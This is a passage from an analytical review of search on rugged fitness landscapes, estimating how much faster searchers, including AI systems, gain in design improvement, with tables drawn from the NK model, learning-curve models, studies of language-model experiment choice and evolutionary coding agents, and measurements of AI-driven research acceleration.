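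The same map helps a searcher combine good designs. In *Tunneling Between Plateaus*, Chen, Whitley and colleagues (2018) used a technique called partition crossover. It takes two good designs, fixes the components on which they agree, and sorts the rest into groups that don't interact with each other, so the searcher can choose the better version of each group separately. With 30 groups, the searcher needs only 30 comparisons to find the best of more than a billion combinations. Simon's burglar has the same advantage with the clicking safe, but partition crossover can identify the groups only by comparing two good designs.

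Chen and colleagues added partition crossover to two of the best search programs for MAX-SAT, which substantially improved both programs on many problems from real applications. One of the combined programs also outperformed the winner of several recent competitions.

Partition crossover should work best on landscapes like the K = 1 landscapes that Durrett and Limic studied, where cut points divide the components that differ between two peaks into many separate groups. When every component interacts with every other, the differing components form a single group, and the technique can only return one of the two original peaks.

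Engineers would first have to learn the contributions. With 100 components and K = 4, the tables have 100 · 2^5 = 3,200 entries. If engineers could measure each contribution separately, every test would reveal 100 entries, and after about 250 random designs only about one entry would be missing on average. If they could measure only the whole product, they would need up to a few thousand well-chosen designs and very precise measurements. Either way, they would physically test only a tiny fraction of the 2^100 possible designs. Computers would then have to find the best design from the tables, which may still be NP-hard. The engineers must also know which components interact before they start.

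### How close to the best a fast method can get

Wright and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time method for finding approximate solutions on any NK landscape, which is relevant because a firm rarely needs the very best design. The most precise results on near-best designs come from research on spin glasses, whose components have two versions and interact with random strengths, much as in the NK model.

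In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, every component interacts with every other, but only in pairs. Andrea Montanari showed in 2019 that an algorithm can get within any fixed margin of the highest peak's height in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of components. The proof assumes that the model has no gap of a certain kind between near-best designs, which is widely believed but unproved. A fast method can therefore come close to the top of some extremely rugged landscapes.

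The gap that Montanari had to exclude appears in other models, for example when components interact in groups of four. David Gamarnik and others call it the overlap gap property, which means that any two designs above a certain height are either very similar or very different. The gap can stop algorithms that are stable, as many are, meaning that a small change in the landscape changes their answer only slightly. Suppose someone replaces a landscape's random numbers a few at a time until none of the original ones are left. A stable algorithm's answer drifts gradually from the one for the original landscape to an unrelated one, so at some point it must be moderately similar to the first. If the gap holds across all the landscapes in between, those two answers can't both be near-best, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one landscape.

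This argument applies only to stable algorithms. Some random systems of linear equations have the overlap gap property, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. The gap is therefore good evidence that climbing and similar methods will get stuck below a certain height, but it doesn't prove that every fast method will.

Chen and Tang's theorem makes a similar barrier plausible for the NK model when K is a fixed fraction of N, but it does not prove that algorithms face one. When every component interacts with every other, a searcher who can only test designs can do no better than drawing them at random. With 100 components, the best of a million random designs has a performance of about 0.64, while the highest peak is at about 0.8.

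## What a far faster searcher gains in each model

The limits in the previous section concern the hardest landscapes. On ordinary ones, how much a faster searcher gains depends on how attempts lead to improvement in each model. The speed-up factor, S, is how many times more attempts per year the faster searcher makes. With S = 1,000, it makes as many attempts in one year as it would in a thousand years at the old pace.

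The published models don't include a far faster searcher. Calculations in this section without a cited source are original and just substitute S into the published formulas. At first they assume that every part of an attempt speeds up equally.

| Model | What improves | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 model, γd* = 1 | Cost is lower by | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| 2011 model, γd* = 3 | Cost is lower by | 10-fold | 100-fold |
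| 2011 model, γd* = 6 | Cost is lower by | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 2011 model, γd* = 10 | Cost is lower by | 2.0-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Random draws, exponential tail with mean 1 | Best performance is higher by | 6.9 units | 13.8 units |
| NK model, one adaptive walk | Height of the final peak | no gain | no gain |
| NK model, one walk per restart | Best peak, in standard deviations above the average peak | 3.2 | 4.9 |
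| Exhaustive search, two versions per component | Additional components | 10 | 20 |

### Ten times cheaper or a thousand times sooner

In the 2011 model, cost eventually becomes proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(γd*), so making S times as many attempts divides the cost by S^(1/(γd*)). When γd* = 3, which gives the typical progress ratio of about 80%, a thousandfold speed-up cuts the product's cost to a tenth.

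The same searcher also reaches any given cost S times sooner. Suppose two searchers start from the same design and work steadily for 50 years, one a thousand times faster than the other. The faster searcher's final product costs a tenth as much as the slower one's, and the faster searcher reached the slower one's final cost after 18 days. "Ten times better" (cost on the same date) and "a thousand times faster" (time to reach the same cost) describe the same result, so adding them together counts it twice.

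The gain is sensitive to the exponent. With the exponent of 0.472 that Mishina measured for the B-17, a thousandfold speed-up would cut labour 26-fold. The estimates that Kortum cites for industrial research correspond to a γd* above 10, so a thousandfold increase in all past research would at most double productivity. Exponents from cost records may also be too high, because Lafond and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in cost to a time trend. If only half of a measured exponent of 1/3 comes from experience, the gain from S = 1,000 is 3.2-fold instead of tenfold.

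Faster search lowers the cost of a young product less than the formula suggests. McNerney and colleagues' full solution contains a constant, t₀, which sets how long the cost curve stays flat at the start. If t₀ is 1,000 attempts and the slower searcher has made only 100, a thousandfold speed-up lowers cost 4.5-fold when γd* = 3. Costs that no redesign can reduce also limit the gain. If raw materials account for a fifth of the present cost, a tenfold reduction in everything else leaves the total at 28% of its present level.

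### Fifty years of effort, then a speed-up

Most products already have a long history when a faster searcher arrives. Suppose γd* is 3 and engineers have worked on a product at a steady pace for 50 years when a searcher with S = 1,000 takes over. In its first year, the searcher makes as many attempts as the engineers would have made in 1,000 years. The total rises from 50 to 1,050 years' worth of attempts, and cost falls to (50/1,050)^(1/3), or 36% of its level at the takeover. The second year adds as many attempts but only about doubles the total, so cost falls to 80% of its level a year earlier.

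| Years after the takeover | Cost at the old pace | Cost with S = 1,000 | Cost with S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 36% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 29% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 21% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 94.1% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 79.4% | 10% | 1.0% |

With S = 1,000, cost falls to 36% of its starting level in the first year of fast search, whereas another year at the old pace would have cut it by less than 1%. Progress then slows. The first halving takes about four months, the second another 2.8 years and the third another 22 years. Extrapolating from the first year would therefore badly overstate later gains. If cost kept falling to 36% of its previous level every year, it would reach about one 25,000th of its starting level after ten years, whereas the model gives 17%.

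After a few years, the yearly rate of improvement hardly depends on S. In the tenth year, cost falls by 3.4% with S = 1,000 and by 3.5% with S = 1,000,000, though the product is already much cheaper in the second case. The rates are similar because the old engineers' work is by then a negligible part of the total, so the tenth year adds about a ninth to the attempts made so far at either speed.

### What raises the yearly rate

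A single speed-up therefore shifts the level of cost, even if attempts were already growing. If a firm's total attempts grow at a continuous rate of 10% a year, its cost falls by 3.3% a year when γd* = 3. Suppose its yearly attempts then jump a thousandfold and keep growing at 10% from the new level. Cost falls to 21% of its starting level in the first year after the jump, and the yearly decline then slows to 5.3% in the tenth year and 3.4% in the thirty-first. In the long run, cost falls at the old rate but is a tenth of what it would have been without the jump.

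At a continuous growth rate of 10% a year, this firm's attempts take about 69 years to increase a thousandfold. A thousandfold jump therefore lets the firm reach each later cost level about 69 years sooner, not a thousand times sooner. A millionfold jump saves about 138 years.

Only faster growth in attempts permanently raises the rate of decline. If the continuous growth rate rose from 10% to 20% a year without any jump, the rate of decline would double. After about 69 years, the firm would catch up with one that had made the thousandfold jump but kept growing at 10%. By then, its total attempts would have increased a millionfold. A firm that grows by adding computers must keep adding them at that pace or keep making each one faster.

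Basnet and Magee's theory contains an exception, because the ideas that search produces become material for further search. In their basic simulation, each operating idea takes part in one attempted combination a year, and the pool of ideas grows by 12.5% a year. If each idea took part in ten attempts a year, the pool would grow by 125% a year. A one-time speed-up in combining ideas would therefore raise the rate of improvement itself.

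That higher rate lasts only while there are new combinations to try. A searcher working a thousand times faster would try all 1,023 combinations of ten basic ideas within weeks, and the rate would then stay high only if science sped up too.

### Restarting after a local peak

On an NK landscape, a faster adaptive walk reaches the same kind of peak sooner and then stops. With 1,000 fully interacting components, the walk takes about a thousand attempts, which would take engineers ten years at 100 attempts a year. A searcher a thousand times faster would finish in less than four days and make no further progress in the rest of the ten years.

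The simplest way to use the remaining time is to start again from another random design and keep the best peak found. If one walk previously filled the available time, the faster searcher can complete S walks. The gain depends on how much the peaks differ in height. Simulations in *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007), on landscapes derived from the NK model, produced peak heights close to a normal distribution. The heights varied widely when K was small and hardly at all when K was medium or large.

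For normally distributed heights, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the expected best of n peaks as

(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the average. This is 3.2 for a thousand restarts and 4.9 for a million. A simpler upper bound, √(2 ln n), appears in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* and makes the diminishing return easy to see. Doubling the bound for a thousand restarts takes a trillion restarts.

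The gains in performance can be small. Suppose a product's peaks average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.015. The best of a thousand peaks would be about 0.75, and the best of a million about 0.77. The formula may overestimate the best of a million, because it assumes a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, while every landscape has a highest peak.

Restarts help the searcher partly because they tend to lead to higher peaks more often than to lower ones. On NK landscapes with 18 components, *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) found that the part of the landscape from which walks lead to a peak tends to grow exponentially with the peak's height. The highest peak is therefore easier to find than any other single peak, though it becomes harder to find as K increases and the number of peaks grows.

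The first few restarts may also bring most of the benefit. Chen and Tang mention a large evolutionary experiment that identified 514 local peaks, of which only 74 were high. Even if a search were equally likely to end on any peak, 30 restarts would have a 99% chance of finding at least one high peak. After that, more speed would help only in choosing among the high peaks.

When every component interacts with every other, restarting amounts to testing more random designs. Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, calculated how high walks end on such landscapes. With 100 components, a walk that accepts any improvement ends at a level that about 0.62% of all designs exceed, which is as good as the best of 160 random designs. A walk that always takes the largest gain ends at a level that 0.40% exceed, which matches the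 best of 250. It ends higher because it makes more attempts, about 270 in total, by testing every neighbour at each step.

A thousand walks of the first kind thus do about as well as 160,000 random designs. If the contributions are normally distributed, one walk ends about 2.7 standard deviations above the average design, the best of a thousand walks ends about 4.5 above it, and the best of a million about 5.8. Chen and Tang's limit implies that the highest peak is more than 11 standard deviations above the average, so a searcher with a millionfold speed-up still gets only about halfway from the average design to the highest peak.

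Exhaustive search would find the highest peak, but it benefits even less from speed. Garey and Johnson (1979) calculated in *Computers and Intractability* that a thousandfold speed-up raises the largest N a method can handle by only about ten if the method takes 2^N steps, and by about six if it takes 3^N steps, as when each component has three versions.

Extra speed helps a searcher far more when it has a better method. If components are arranged in a row and interact only with their neighbours, a thousandfold speed-up lets a searcher using dynamic programming handle a thousand times as many components, or five more interactions for each.

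### Tests that cannot be hurried

The discussion so far has assumed that every part of an attempt becomes faster. *The Problem-Solving Process* describes trial and error in product development as a cycle of conceiving a solution, building a physical or virtual prototype, running it, and analysing the result. Faster thinking shortens the first and last phases, but it shortens the middle two only if a simulation can replace the physical prototype.

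If a share f of each attempt takes as long as before, the number of attempts per year rises by a factor of

1 / (f + (1−f)/S).

This formula is Amdahl's law from computer science. The speedup stays below 1/f however large S becomes. If slow tests take 10% of the time in each attempt, the whole search speeds up by less than a factor of ten.

| Share of each attempt that stays slow | Real speed-up, S = 1,000 | Real speed-up, S = 1,000,000 | Fall in cost when γd* = 3, S = 1,000 | Fall in cost when γd* = 3, S = 1,000,000 |
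|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 7.9-fold | 10-fold |
| 1% | 91 | 100 | 4.5-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |

Once slow tests take up 1% of the time in an attempt, speeding up the rest a millionfold helps little more than speeding it up a thousandfold. Luuk (2026) likewise found in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that even an ideal searcher needed 902 units of time with slow physical tests, compared with 9.4 with fast digital ones.

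The cap applies to attempts made one after another. A firm with a thousand test rigs can test a thousand proposals at once, and in the 2011 model it would lose little by doing so, because proposals don't depend on the current design. In the earlier ten-component example, after a million attempts only one in 133,000 succeeds, so a batch of a thousand would rarely contain two successes. The firm still has to pay for every test. An adaptive walk benefits less from parallel testing, since each step starts from the result of the previous one.

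Some tests are slow because faults appear only when people use the product. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the boards. Through interviews, they identified 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and whose causes the engineers had found. Twenty-two had surprised both the designers and the users.

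The placing machine used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. It worked well in the laboratory with sample boards from the factory, which happened to be green, but in the factory it sometimes failed on light yellow boards. It had never occurred to the workers to mention the yellow boards, or to the designers to ask about them.

In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem already existed while the designers were working. In ten of those cases, the designers had this information but missed its importance. For example, they knew the factory used solder paste, but in the laboratory they stuck components down with adhesive tape to avoid the rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the mounds of paste pushed components sideways.

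A much faster searcher might have foreseen many of these 15 problems. Von Hippel and Tyre explain that designers rarely foresee such problems because a board and a machine have too many properties that could interact, and because a property such as colour matters only after the designers have chosen a camera. If there were 10,000 pairs of properties to consider, an engineer checking 20 a day would need 500 working days. A searcher a thousand times faster would need half a day, but it would still have to know that yellow boards existed.

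The other seven problems came from changes after the machines were installed. In five cases, users had learned to want something different. In two, engineers had changed other parts of the process. For example, they made a plastic coating on the boards thinner, and the inspection machine's laser began to reflect off the metal underneath. Thinking longer about the original factory would not have revealed this. A faster searcher could repair such faults sooner, but new ones would still appear as fast as people changed the factory.

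These proportions come from two machines in one company, and the study left out problems whose causes were unknown, so other products may differ greatly. Most of the faults present from the start showed up within a month of installation. As an illustration, if a new version takes nine months to design and build and then needs a month in a factory to reveal its main faults, factory use takes 10% of the time spent on each version. Even if design and construction were instant, a single factory could test only 12 versions a year, one after another.

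von Hippel and Tyre note that a complete and accurate simulation would move all such failures into the laboratory, as flight simulators do for pilots' mistakes. They also warn that this can be complex and costly. The adhesive tape shows how a simulation can fail, since it left out the one property of solder paste that turned out to matter.

### Speed compared with redesign

A searcher can also change how the product's components interact. In the 2011 model, halving the design complexity d* doubles the exponent, which squares the gain from a given number of attempts. With γ = 1 and d* = 6, a thousandfold increase in attempts lowers cost 3.2-fold. If a redesign reduces d* to 3, the same increase lowers cost tenfold. Without the redesign, a tenfold reduction would require a millionfold increase in attempts.

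The redesign doesn't make past attempts more productive, so its benefit appears gradually. Suppose a ten-component product has γ = 1, each component affects four components including itself, and engineers have made a million attempts. By the 2011 formulas, cost has fallen to 2.3% of its starting level, and the next halving requires 15 million more attempts. If the engineers now reduce connectivity from four to two without changing the present cost, the next halving takes about 21,000 attempts. The redesign speeds up that halving 720-fold and the one after it 2,900-fold.

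This comparison favours redesign because it assumes that engineers can remove half the interactions with no effort or downside. Standardising the connections between parts takes work and may rule out good designs, and the new arrangement needs its own slow tests. But a searcher with a thousand times more attempts could reasonably use a large share of them to look for such an arrangement.

Skill in choosing proposals can act like either speed or redesign. A searcher who can reject nine out of ten bad proposals without testing them, and never rejects a good one, gains about as much as from making ten times as many attempts. This again shifts only the level. If skill makes very cheap versions of each component more common, it lowers γ, and halving γ has the same effect on the exponent as halving d*.

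The distinction between level and rate disappears if proposals improve along with the design. In the earlier example, where each attempt lowers expected cost by a quarter, a searcher a thousand times faster would make a thousand times as many of these reductions each year, for as long as its proposals kept improving with the design.

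## AI systems as searchers, 2025 and 2026

The calculations in the last section mostly vary the number of attempts a searcher makes per year. But an AI system may also choose its attempts better or worse than people do. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied this using simulated searchers and language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can also write programs. Surveys and company records add some evidence from working laboratories.

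### Intelligence as the chance of a perfect choice

Luuk simulated a searcher on NK landscapes with 100 components. At each step, the searcher tests a change to one component. With probability β it picks the available change that brings the largest gain, and otherwise it picks at random, so β stands for intelligence. If a share r of the available changes are improvements, the chance of picking an improvement is

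π(β) = β + (1−β)r.

The speed-up from a more intelligent searcher is the ratio of the two searchers' chances, which Luuk gives as equation 5.2:

M = [β_high + (1−β_high)r] / [β_low + (1−β_low)r].

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a regular searcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If half of the available changes are improvements, the superintelligent searcher is only 1.7 times as fast, because random picks work well too. If one change in 100 is an improvement, the ratio rises to 8.3. As the share of improvements, r, approaches zero, the speed ratio, M, approaches 0.9/0.1, or nine.

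The simulations also include changes that never affect performance and changes that become available only after others have succeeded. The searcher starts with either 70% or 10% of the components already settled, and a test takes either 1 or 100 units of time. In two of the six settings, ten components also need approval, which makes their tests 20 times as long when tests are fast and five times as long when they are slow. The table gives the time until the last improvement, averaged over 100 simulations.

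| Setting | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% settled, no useless changes, fast tests | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% settled, 3 useless changes per real one, fast tests | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| 10% settled, 9 useless changes per real one, fast tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| The same, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| 10% settled, 9 useless changes per real one, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
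| The same, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

All the speed-ups stay below nine. They can exceed the value the formula gives for the starting pool, because r falls as the searcher uses up the good changes.

The perfect searcher (β = 1) makes about nine successful tests and almost no unsuccessful ones, whether tests are slow or fast. The gap between 902 and 9.4 units therefore comes mainly from the assumption that a slow test takes 100 times as long as a fast one. The two settings also differ in ruggedness, with K = 6 for slow tests and K = 4 for fast ones.

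With approvals, the superintelligent searcher takes 51.5 units of time instead of 10.5, a delay of about two approvals. The regular searcher loses a similar amount of time, but its proportional loss is much smaller because it was already taking 90 units, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

All the searchers reached about the same final performance regardless of intelligence, after 9 to 12 successes on average. Luuk's searcher never retries a rejected change, even though it may succeed once another component is different. The simulated search can therefore end at a design that isn't a local peak.

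### Where the ninefold ceiling comes from

The ceiling of nine is the ratio of two numbers that Luuk chose. Nobody has measured how often human researchers pick the best available change, and a different baseline gives a different ceiling. With β = 0.0009 for the weaker searcher, the ceiling is 1,000, but the simulated speed-ups reach only 82. This is because the pool holds only about a thousand changes and the searcher tests none of them twice, so even random picking finds the good ones fairly soon.

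Equation 5.2 also assumes that the regular searcher's β stays at 0.1 however rare good changes become, so at least one pick in ten succeeds on average, even if only one change in a billion helps. In the models of Muth and of McNerney and colleagues, by contrast, the chance of success keeps falling as the design improves. If the weaker searcher instead picked entirely at random and one change in a million were an improvement, a searcher with β = 0.9 would be 900,000 times as fast. The equation is correct for the two searchers it describes, but it doesn't limit how much faster AI could be than people.

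Luuk also argues that any search must take at least the number of necessary successes multiplied by the time per test. This is true only if each test covers one change. A searcher that could predict which nine changes work well together could make all nine and test the finished design once, in 100 units of time instead of about 900.

The searcher can't redesign the landscape either. The interactions, the order in which changes become available and the time per test all stay fixed. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest structural commitment and concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster. The reply is that a new instrument must itself pass slow tests. That is true, but the time it saves later may exceed the time those tests take. If one test of 100 time units validated an instrument that cut later tests to 10 units each, nine improvements would take 190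 units instead of 900.

According to Luuk, the model captures self-improvement on a small scale, because one success can make many further changes available. But a success never raises β or shortens a test, and those are the main ways an AI system could improve its own search. The searcher also cannot reduce the number of interactions, although in the 2011 model doing so can help more than a large increase in speed.

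### Language models choosing what to test

Luuk assumes a value for the searcher's skill, but researchers can also measure skill on a landscape whose best design they know. Karim and Keon (2026) measured it for five language models in *Explore or Confirm?*. Their NK landscape has four components with 20 versions each, which makes 160,000 designs. Each component's contribution depends on its own version and its neighbour's. They also used measured landscapes for two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, and scrambled the names of the amino acids so that no model could answer from memory.

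Each searcher could make 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. It started from a design worth 6.87 on the NK landscape, where the best design was worth 8.76. Only the top 7% of designs worked, and the simulated laboratory rejected orders for the others. Each measurement had random error with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value, so the searcher had to divide its measurements between trying new designs and remeasuring earlier ones.

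This error can often make the worse of two designs look better. Suppose two designs have true values of 8.0 and 7.7. If the searcher measures each one once, the worse design gives the higher reading about 36% of the time. With four readings of each, the worse design has the higher average about 23% of the time. The landscape models in earlier sections mostly leave out this problem, because their searchers always know whether a change has helped.

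Karim and Keon compared the language models with simple programs. One, the guessing rule, measures its best design a fixed number of times each round and uses its other measurements to test neighbours of that design. Another, the model-guided rule, estimates how much each version of each component adds to performance, then tries the new designs with the highest predicted performance.

| Searcher | NK: share of repeats | NK: value of final design | GB1: share of repeats | GB1: value of final design |
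|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |
| Model-guided rule | 37.6% | 7.93 | 22.6% | 5.61 |

On the NK landscape, every language model scored lower than both rules. Three of them used most of their measurements to repeat earlier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few and often chose a final design that it had measured only once. On GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than the guessing rule, though Karim and Keon consider its lead uncertain. The comparison slightly favours the guessing rule, because they chose its number of repeats after seeing which number worked best.

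The three models that repeated designs too often had run short of new ones to try. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, all three repeated less. On GB1, the final designs of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 were then nearly as good as the guessing rule's. Explaining how the landscape worked hardly changed the share of repeats.

Without the list, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different designs on GB1 in 60 measurements. In the landscape models, each attempt is a new proposal, so a count of tests can greatly overstate the number of attempts. A laboratory that ran a thousand times as many tests would not make a thousand times as many attempts if most of the tests repeated old ones.

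These results don't set a limit on AI systems in general. Several of the models are well behind the current frontier, and Karim and Keon deliberately gave them no tools. A system that can run programs could itself use the model-guided rule.

### A language model that writes the search rule

In *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (February 2026), Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas also used a language model to write the program that controls a search. The search changes a chosen number of components at each attempt and keeps the result unless performance falls. The program sets how many components to change, the same choice that Kauffman and colleagues analysed as search distance.

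The researchers first ran 300 searches with simple rules on a landscape with N = 50 and K = 2. They summarised the results in a table and gave it to the language model Claude Sonnet 4, which turned it into a program. These are some of the entries, with performance measured as the sum of the 50 contributions.

| Current performance | Components changed | Chance of improvement | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
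| 20 to 25 | 1 | 50.8% | 0.307 |
| 20 to 25 | 25 | 86.5% | 2.219 |
| 30 to 32 | 1 | 16.6% | 0.083 |
| 30 to 32 | 5 | 6.5% | 0.046 |
| 34 to 36 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.001 |
| 34 to 36 | 2 | 3.3% | 0.012 |

The entries show how an NK search slows down. For a poor design, changing half of the components at once usually helps. For a design in the low thirties, changing one component works better than changing many. At 34 to 36, a single change succeeds only once in 500 attempts, probably because many of the searches had reached local peaks. Changing two components at once works better in that range.

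Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas then tested the program on 15 landscapes, running 100 searches of up to 10,000 attempts on each. The program reached an average performance of 36.94 (0.74 per component), compared with 36.32 (0.73) for always changing five components and 35.21 (0.70) for always changing one. The 0.70 is close to the 0.71 that Kauffman and Weinberger found for adaptive walks with K = 2.

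The program came first on all 15 landscapes, and again when the researchers raised K to 3 and 4 without rewriting the program. Its advantage nearly disappears if only each method's best search is counted. The highest performance in any of its 1,500 searches was 39.12, compared with 38.98 for the rule of always changing one component. Many restarts can therefore make up for much of a weaker method's disadvantage, at least on landscapes this small and smooth.

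The language model needed data from earlier searches to find the rule and did not work it out by reasoning about the landscape. When it received only a verbal description instead of the table, its program did worse than the simple rules.

### When searchers learn from the same source

The benefit of restarts depends on how different the searches are. Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, simulated 100 firms on landscapes with 48 interdependent yes-or-no decisions. Each firm improves by single changes and learns from other firms only when no single change helps. In one version, firms copy the best competitor they can observe. In another, each firm checks which practices suit its own design before choosing from a shared list of practices common to several leading firms.

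Copying the best competitor reduced the diversity of the firms' designs by 0.140 over the second half of the simulation, and choosing from the list reduced it by 0.060. Diversity mattered for later discoveries. Starting with the least diverse group of firms made the best design they found worse, by about 13 times as much as taking the shared practices from random firms instead of leading ones did.

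Almirall and Tucci also changed the landscape halfway through the simulation. A complete change moved 98 to 100% of firms off their local peaks, so they could again improve through single changes. Industries with little diversity benefited on average because they had run out of improvements. Diverse industries lost more because their shared practices no longer worked as well, but they still finished ahead.

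The searchers in this model are firms, and AI is only part of the motivation for it. Almirall and Tucci cite an experiment in which writers with access to AI-generated ideas wrote stories that readers judged more creative but that were more alike. If many copies of one AI system propose similar designs, they may have the same problem as firms that copy a leader.

By the formulas in the last section, if the results of any two restarts had a correlation of 0.5, the best of a thousand would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average peak, instead of 3.2 if they were independent. Fewer than 60 independent restarts would do about as well. Similarity between searchers can therefore waste much of an increase in speed. The 0.5 is only illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation for AI systems that design products.

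### Whether evolutionary coding agents slow down

Evolutionary coding agents, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), are the existing AI systems most like the searchers in these models. Such an agent keeps a collection of programs, uses a language model to modify some of them, tests the results automatically and keeps the better ones.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The FM Agent*, describe a similar system from the Chinese company Baidu. It divides its programs among several "islands" that mostly evolve separately but occasionally exchange programs, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on a local peak. One of its tasks is to write faster programs for graphics processors, where memory access, the grouping of parallel calculations and the order of instructions all affect one another. These programs ran about 2 to 21 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler. Such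 final scores show that the search works, but not how its gains shrink as attempts accumulate.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It reports five runs each of two systems, AdaEvolve and GEPA, on a puzzle about packing shapes made of squares. Both systems kept improving as they used more computation, but their later gains were at most roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of computation added about as much improvement as the previous doubling, or less.

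The scores are based on Elo ratings, the chess system in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. On that scale, Muth's random search would produce scores that rise with the logarithm of the number of draws. Suppose one searcher makes n random draws and another makes m draws from the same population. Each of the n + m draws is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first searcher has the best draw are n to m. Ten times as many draws therefore add 400 points, whatever the distribution.

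We would therefore expect this flattening from a blind search. But the ratings depend only on which result is better, so we can't tell from them whether the underlying performance follows a power law or something slower. The comparable curves for humans bent upwards, with each doubling of effort bringing a larger gain than the last. This would make sense if people learned about the puzzle as they worked and their proposals improved along with their solutions. The models predict no slowdown in that case.

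Other measurements cover too short a range to settle the question. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), increasing the number of calls to a language model from 45 to 200 raised the success rate of programs that control a simulated machine from 40% to 70%. If the rate started near zero, the first 45 calls added an average of about 0.9 percentage points each, and the next 155 added about 0.2 each. The failure rate halved with 4.4 times as many calls, which is close to the drop in cost that the 2011 model predicts for γd* = 2. But many curves fit two data points, and the model describes production costs rather than failure rates.

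*Position* (2026) compares two methods over 12 rounds of revision. One improved throughout, while the other soon levelled off, so the method can matter as much as the problem. According to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), the advantage of evolutionary coding agents over simpler methods, such as drawing independent samples, depends heavily on the task, the starting point, the test and the language model.

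In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that agents also searched closer to their earlier attempts as their scores rose. The study covered ten machine-learning competitions, with up to ten complete attempts per run. Human competitors showed the same pattern, which agrees with Kauffman and colleagues' advice to search far from poor designs and close to good ones. The agents' solutions differed more from what other competitors had tried than medal-winning human solutions did, but they scored lower. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, likewise found that agents' new approaches often weren't robust enough to improve performance. Both studies mainly used models from 2025, so they provide little evidence of how well the best current systems turn new ideas into gains.

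### Scientists with more ideas than tests

AI has sped up some parts of research more than others. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (*AI in Science*, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half of these scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026).

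Saving seven hours a week lets a scientist who works 40 hours do about 21% more work in the same time. In the 2011 model with γd* = 3, making 21% more attempts from the start would lower cost by only about 6%. Even this may be too high. An idea counts as an attempt only once somebody tests it, so the estimate assumes that tests increase as fast as ideas, and the growing backlogs suggest that for many scientists they don't.

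A backlog isn't necessarily wasteful, since a scientist with more ideas can choose better ones to test. But the scientists surveyed also reported a shift towards safer questions and substantial time spent checking AI output. The survey relied on their own estimates and didn't measure the quality of the resulting designs or theories. It supports the claim that slow tests limit the gain from faster thinking, but it doesn't show whether the remaining ideas are getting harder to find.

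Some fields avoid this bottleneck. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, computers can carry out every stage of the work, including the decisive check. AI research lies in between, because its experiments run on computers but can need a great deal of computing power.

### Measurements at AI companies

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated from a capability index that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR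 tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

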